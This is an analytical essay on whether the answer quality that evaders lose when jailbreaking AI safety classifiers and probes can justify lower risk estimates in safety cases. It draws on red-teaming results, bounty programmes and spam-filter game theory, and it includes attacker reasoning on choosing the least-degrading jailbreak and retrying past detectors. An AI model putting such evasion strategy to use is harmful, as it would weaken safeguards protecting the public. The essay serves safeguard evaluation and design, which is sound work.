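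The limit also varies widely between cyber tests. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for its own restricted Mythos model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Mythos would fall to GLM-5.3's level if it lost a seventh of its success rate. But the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Astra could lose about three quarters of its success rate before GLM-5.3 caught up. The task matters as much as the models, because closed models seem to keep their largest lead on long chains of dependent steps, where small errors also do the most damage.

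The gap between open and closed models changes from month to month. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points, since January. The newest estimate is shorter, though it uses a different index. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

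The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattacks. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was larger on the 32-step attack than on single tasks, though AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 from October. The Straits Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, puts the same model about four months behind.

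These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that it may grow to nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and American companies are making it harder to train on their models' outputs.

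The quality lost to evasion can be expressed in months of model progress and compared with how far open models lag behind. If evasion sets a model back two months and open models are four months behind, the weakened answer is still two months ahead of what any downloadable model could produce.

The study of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models allows a rough check. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 8 points higher on Epoch AI's index than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out about four months earlier. That gap happens to match the average gap between closed and open models. After the average loss from a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests, so a typical jailbreak set it back by less than four months of progress. But those jailbreaks didn't have to evade a probe, and having to do so might add to the loss.

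That advantage didn't last. GLM-5.2, released in June, four months after Opus 4.6, scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's test, compared with an average of 87.3% for jailbroken Opus 4.6. The comparison is loose because the two teams ran the test differently, but it suggests that a weakened answer worth the trouble in February can be pointless by summer. By then, the closed company will usually have released a stronger model, and the same comparison will apply to that one.

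Open models that people could use instead are already capable of serious harm. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models*. So when an open model can match the weakened answer someone gets by evading a closed model's detector, the evasion adds little harm, but the person may still do a lot of harm.

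Not everyone uses the best alternative, either. The largest open models need expensive hardware or a rented server. Price is a small obstacle for someone with access. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which helps only if its errors vary between attempts. But a person who doesn't know that open models exist, or can't set one up, may gain from a weakened answer that an informed attacker would ignore.

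The laboratory trial compared participants who could use language models with participants who had only the internet, so it probably overstates what closed models add for someone who can also use an open-weight model. When the trial began, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 142 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 143 for Claude Opus 4 and 147 for OpenAI's o3, two of the models that participants could use.

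The comparison is still missing for dangerous biology, where a small loss of quality might matter most. AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other fields. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

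## Whether a safeguard may count on evaders getting worse answers

If evading a detector weakens an answer, the developer could lower its estimate of how much harm its model enables accordingly. This resembles an older idea from spam filtering, that a filter can work by making spammers give something up to evade it.

### What evasion costs a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who alters messages to get past it. The spammer gains something when a message gets through and pays for every change. They find the cheapest changes that would make the filter pass the message, and make them only if

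cost of the changes < gain from getting through

In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for a delivered message and, in two of the three versions, lost 1 for each word added or replaced. If a message needs 12 extra words to get past the filter, the spammer adds them and gains 8 points overall. If it needs 25, evasion would lose them 5 points, so they leave the message alone and the filter catches it. The penalty can also account for damage to the message itself, since a spammer won't alter an email so heavily that it no longer helps sell the product.

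Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The need to preserve meaning therefore saved 73 of the filter's original 387 catches against synonyms, but none against added words, which leave the sales pitch intact. A second filter, designed to anticipate the spammer's changes, gave much more protection. It missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms.

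The defender loses one point for every spam message the filter misses, however badly the spammer has mangled it, so the game leaves out the benefit that the damage argument claims. The spammer sends the message whether evasion loses him 12 points or none, and the defender does equally badly in both cases. In this game, a penalty for evasion helps the defender only when it makes the spammer give up. Working out whether a weakened message also does less harm requires a separate calculation.

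The model also assumes that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers and demonstrated them on spam data. Many probes are also linear, but these methods can't be applied to probes directly because a customer can't see the activations a probe takes as input or set them directly.

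### How much a loss adds to blocking

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts, each of which would get a full-quality answer if there were no detector. The detector blocks 800 and lets 200 through. If harm is proportional to quality, the harm that remains, counted in full-quality answers, is

attempts × (1 − recall) × (1 − loss of quality)

An 8% loss of quality leaves the equivalent of 184 full-quality answers, and a 40% loss leaves 120. Blocking removes 800 answers' worth of harm, and the loss of quality removes another 16 or 80, so blocking provides 98% of the protection in the first case and 91% in the second. An 8% loss reduces harm as much as raising recall from 80% to 81.6%, and a 40% loss as much as raising it to 88%.

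If harm is all-or-nothing, the average loss hardly matters, because protection depends on how many answers fall below the quality needed to do harm. The loss adds no protection if all 200 answers stay above that threshold, and it removes all the remaining harm if they all fall below it. In practice the answers will vary, and if a quarter of them fall below the threshold, 150 harmful answers remain, whatever the average loss was.

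Even these figures may overstate the detector's benefit, because the loss doesn't apply to requests that get through without attempting evasion. If such requests make up 100 of the 200, the remaining harm is 192 after an 8% loss and 160 after a 40% loss.

A developer can also easily count the loss of quality twice, because a pass mark like the one in Anthropic's red-teaming already excludes the worst answers from the count of successes. Suppose 200 answers lose an average of 40% of their quality, and testers count only 140 as successes because the other 60 are too poor. The remaining harm equals that of 120 undegraded answers, but a developer who subtracted 40% from the 140 successes would report 84.

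### Delay and damage in a safety case

A developer may justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system's risk is acceptably low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rest on what the model can't do from those that rest on measures against misuse. An argument that evaders get worse answers belongs partly to both kinds, because the developer accepts that its model is dangerous but claims that anyone who evades the detector gets, in effect, a less capable one. To support this claim, testers would have to try as hard to get good answers while evading the detector as they would when testing whether a model is dangerous at all.

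Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out such a case for a hypothetical assistant. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes them. A model of uplift then turns those times into an estimate of annual harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

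The developer makes this estimate with the guarded assistant available and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. The chance of success depends on how much time people are willing to spend. The safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the person needs answered, Q is how many they would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time they spend on evasion. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given amount of time, p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them.

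For example, a project that needs 40 answers at two a day takes 20 days. Say it then has a 10% chance of success. If evasion takes another 30 days, the person reaches the same 10% after 50 days. Safeguards reduce harm in this model because fewer people will persist that long. If 100 people would spend 20 days on the project but only 20 of them would spend 50, the expected number of successes falls from 10 to 2. (This ignores the small chance that somebody succeeds earlier.)

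The equation has no term for worse answers. Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that people facing safeguards make the same requests in the same order. A developer could add the loss as a factor k:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = k × p_pre(r/Q)

If k is 0.6, the expected number of successes falls from 2 to 1.2. But k is the share of the *chance of success* that remains after evasion, which can be very different from the share of answer quality that remains.

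Red-teaming could still reveal a loss of quality, because the developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer. But the red-teamers see their score after every submission and keep working on a request until the score is high enough. A poor answer therefore makes them spend more time, which is counted in the model as delay. A real attacker gets no score and may act on a wrong answer.

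Clymer and colleagues consider penalising red-teamers heavily for each wrong submission, since false information would set a real novice back. They regard this as the most realistic option, but their main example uses a more cautious one without penalties. Penalties are also realistic only if red-teamers don't know the answers, which is hard to arrange when the same people test the same questions for months.

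Making evaders' answers worse has one advantage over delaying them. The first person to find a jailbreak may spend 50 hours on it, but if they publish it, the next person needs only a few minutes. Any damage the jailbreak does to answers still affects everyone who copies it. That damage may also be harder to overcome by trying repeatedly, if the model makes the same mistakes each time.

Delaying an attacker gives the developer time to act. Someone who spends weeks looking for a way past the safeguards is likely to trigger them repeatedly, and the developer can ban the account or retrain the detector. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens if a jailbreak that works on all requests suddenly appears. With their illustrative settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, longer than the one month they allow the developer to respond. They assumed that the jailbroken assistant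 would behave as if it had no safeguards. If the jailbreak also damaged answers, the risk would rise more slowly, but a developer that relied on this to justify a slower response could respond too late if the damage turned out to be small.

### The case for counting the loss

Anthropic counts weakened answers as part of the case for its safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it writes that even successful jailbreaks "can substantially degrade model capabilities". Anthropic thinks a non-expert misusing its models would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that gives thin or unreliable answers would be much less useful than one that preserves the model's full ability.

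The main evidence comes from a public challenge that tested an earlier version of Anthropic's text classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four completed all eight. Averaged over the questions, answers from successful jailbreaks earned 4.8 rubric points, 31% fewer than the 7.0 earned by a model without refusal training.

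But the average pass mark was 4.4, and on six of the eight questions the average jailbreak answer scored within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Anthropic acknowledges that people probably moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, instead of improving their answers. The 31% is therefore largely a result of where Anthropic set the pass mark. On one question, the jailbreak answers outscored the unrestricted ones, 4.8 to 4.4. Anthropic also cites an internal trial as evidence of a loss, but it tested only one jailbreak, so it can't show whether others also make answers worse.

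Anthropic's overall conclusion rests mainly on how hard such jailbreaks are to find and how quickly the company can notice and respond to them. It doesn't depend much on this evidence. Relying on an uncertain loss of answer quality in this limited way is reasonable, because the rest of the argument could hold without it.

Two reasons for counting the loss are stronger than the challenge results. First, a developer with a very good detector cares mostly about the harm that remains. If harm is proportional to quality, a 40% loss in quality removes 40% of the harm from evaders, whether 200 of them get through or two. Second, a developer that ignores a real loss will overestimate the harm from evasion, and might then lower its detector's threshold and refuse more legitimate experts for little benefit. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies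 unnecessarily.

The argument is also stronger for probes than for the text classifiers in Anthropic's challenge, because a probe's score depends on the answering model's internal states.

### The case against relying on it

Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reached a different conclusion a year later. They recommend that safety cases for frontier models, the most capable ones, not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing capability, mainly because the average loss shrank as Claude models improved and their strongest attack caused almost none. Developers tend to reuse a safety argument when they release the next model, and an argument that relies on this loss may get weaker just as the model becomes more dangerous.

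That attack probably evaded a text classifier, so it doesn't prove that attackers can evade a probe without getting worse answers. But a developer making a safety case has to show that the risk is low. Until someone has measured a loss in answer quality from evading probes, the developer has no basis for lowering its risk estimate to account for one.

The attacks that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 greatly reduced its accuracy, but Anthropic did not count on future attacks doing the same. It replaced the classifier that checked prompts with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. The new system cost about 50% more to run, which Anthropic could have avoided by keeping the old system and trusting the loss of quality to protect people. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 against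 the old one, or roughly half as many per attempt.

A developer might also fail to notice when the loss of quality disappears. Suppose evaders' answers improve from 50% of full quality to 95%. If a bounty programme pays a fixed sum for any answer of at least half quality, the number of successful reports might not change. Anthropic's programme partly avoids this problem because its rewards range from $1,500 to $26,000 and are larger for jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability and work on more questions. This gives red-teamers a reason to look for attacks that reduce answer quality very little.

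### The smallest loss and the average loss

The spammer in the 2004 model looks for the easiest way past the filter. A capable attacker does much the same with jailbreaks, so the average loss of quality over a list of known attacks is a poor guide to the answers they will get. If nine attacks reduce quality by 40% and a tenth reduces it by 2%, the average is about 36%, but an attacker who has all ten will use the tenth and lose only 2%.

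An attack also has to get past the detector. Suppose one attack gets through 90% of the time and reduces quality by 35%, while another gets through half the time and reduces it by 5%. On a single attempt, the first yields an average of 0.59 of a full-quality answer, and the second yields 0.48. But the attacker can see when the detector blocks an attempt and try again, so the second attack is better if retrying is easy. Account bans make retrying harder and may push the attacker back to the first attack. Evaluators therefore have to test the detector, the bans and the loss of quality together.

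The smallest known loss is also only an upper limit on the smallest loss evaders could achieve, because finding more attacks can lower it but never raise it. How low it gets depends heavily on who is searching. In tests of a later two-stage system of text classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that got every target question answered in nearly full detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a safety case based on the bounty results alone would have missed them.

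The average loss in answer quality is more useful when many different people misuse a model, but it has to weight each attack by how many people use it. Suppose 70 of 100 evaders use the first attack they find and lose 30% of the quality, while the other 30 use the best attack and lose 2%. The average loss is 21.6%. If the best attack becomes public and 95 people use it, the average falls to 3.4%, even though the list of attacks hasn't changed.

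The average should also reflect how much harm each person can do. Suppose that before the attack becomes public, each of the 30 skilled evaders could do ten times as much harm as each of the others. Weighted by harm, the average loss is only 7.3%. The weighted and unweighted averages may be close for fraud, where many unskilled people each do a little damage, but the smallest loss is the safer figure for a weapon that one competent person could build.

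Even a safety case about novices has to use the smallest loss in answer quality among the jailbreaks a novice could obtain, rather than the average loss. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Such a person can copy a jailbreak from the internet or buy one, so the red team in their example may do the same. The jailbreaks a novice could obtain also include those that more skilled people find and share after the model's release.

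### Counting only a loss that testers have measured

Zhu and colleagues say that risk assessments should not discount the uplift from a jailbroken model without testing the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. Under this standard, a developer could subtract a measured loss but could not assume that evaders generally get worse answers. For an activation-based detector, the developer would also have to specify the detector, since retraining a probe changes which activations it flags.

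A developer might usefully claim that ten skilled red-teamers, paid more for better answers, spent 500 hours trying to evade a particular probe on a particular model, and that their best attack still lost at least 25% of baseline accuracy on 400 hard chemistry problems. The developer could use the lower end of the margin of error for that loss, and would need to show separately how a loss of that size affects someone's chance of success. It should also recalculate the risk assuming no loss. If the risk is acceptable only with the loss included, the safety case depends on nobody finding a better attack.

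A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for rating jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards already counts worse answers in a safeguard's favor, one jailbreak at a time. It rates severity from 0 to 4 using four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. If a jailbreak produces many outputs and only some work, the first score falls, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. If that score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

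Anthropic illustrates the comparison with existing tools using Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer that lowers its risk estimate because evaders get worse answers therefore also has to say when that claim applies, since the attacker's alternatives keep changing.

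The scale also limits how far a jailbreak's unreliability can lower its rating. Reviewers can raise the calculated rating but can't lower it. They may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, such as one revealing a new critical flaw in common software, even when the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. This exception makes sense for all-or-nothing harm, where one good answer among many bad ones may be enough to cause the harm.

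But the scale rates only known jailbreaks. That helps a developer decide which to fix first, while a safety case must also cover those found later. Regular retesting would reduce this gap. Anthropic expects to publish reports on the risks of its models and the strength of its safeguards every three to six months, and it could repeat the measurements for each report. A developer would need to retest sooner if it introduced a new model, retrained a probe, or learned of a new attack that degrades answers less than those in the last test.
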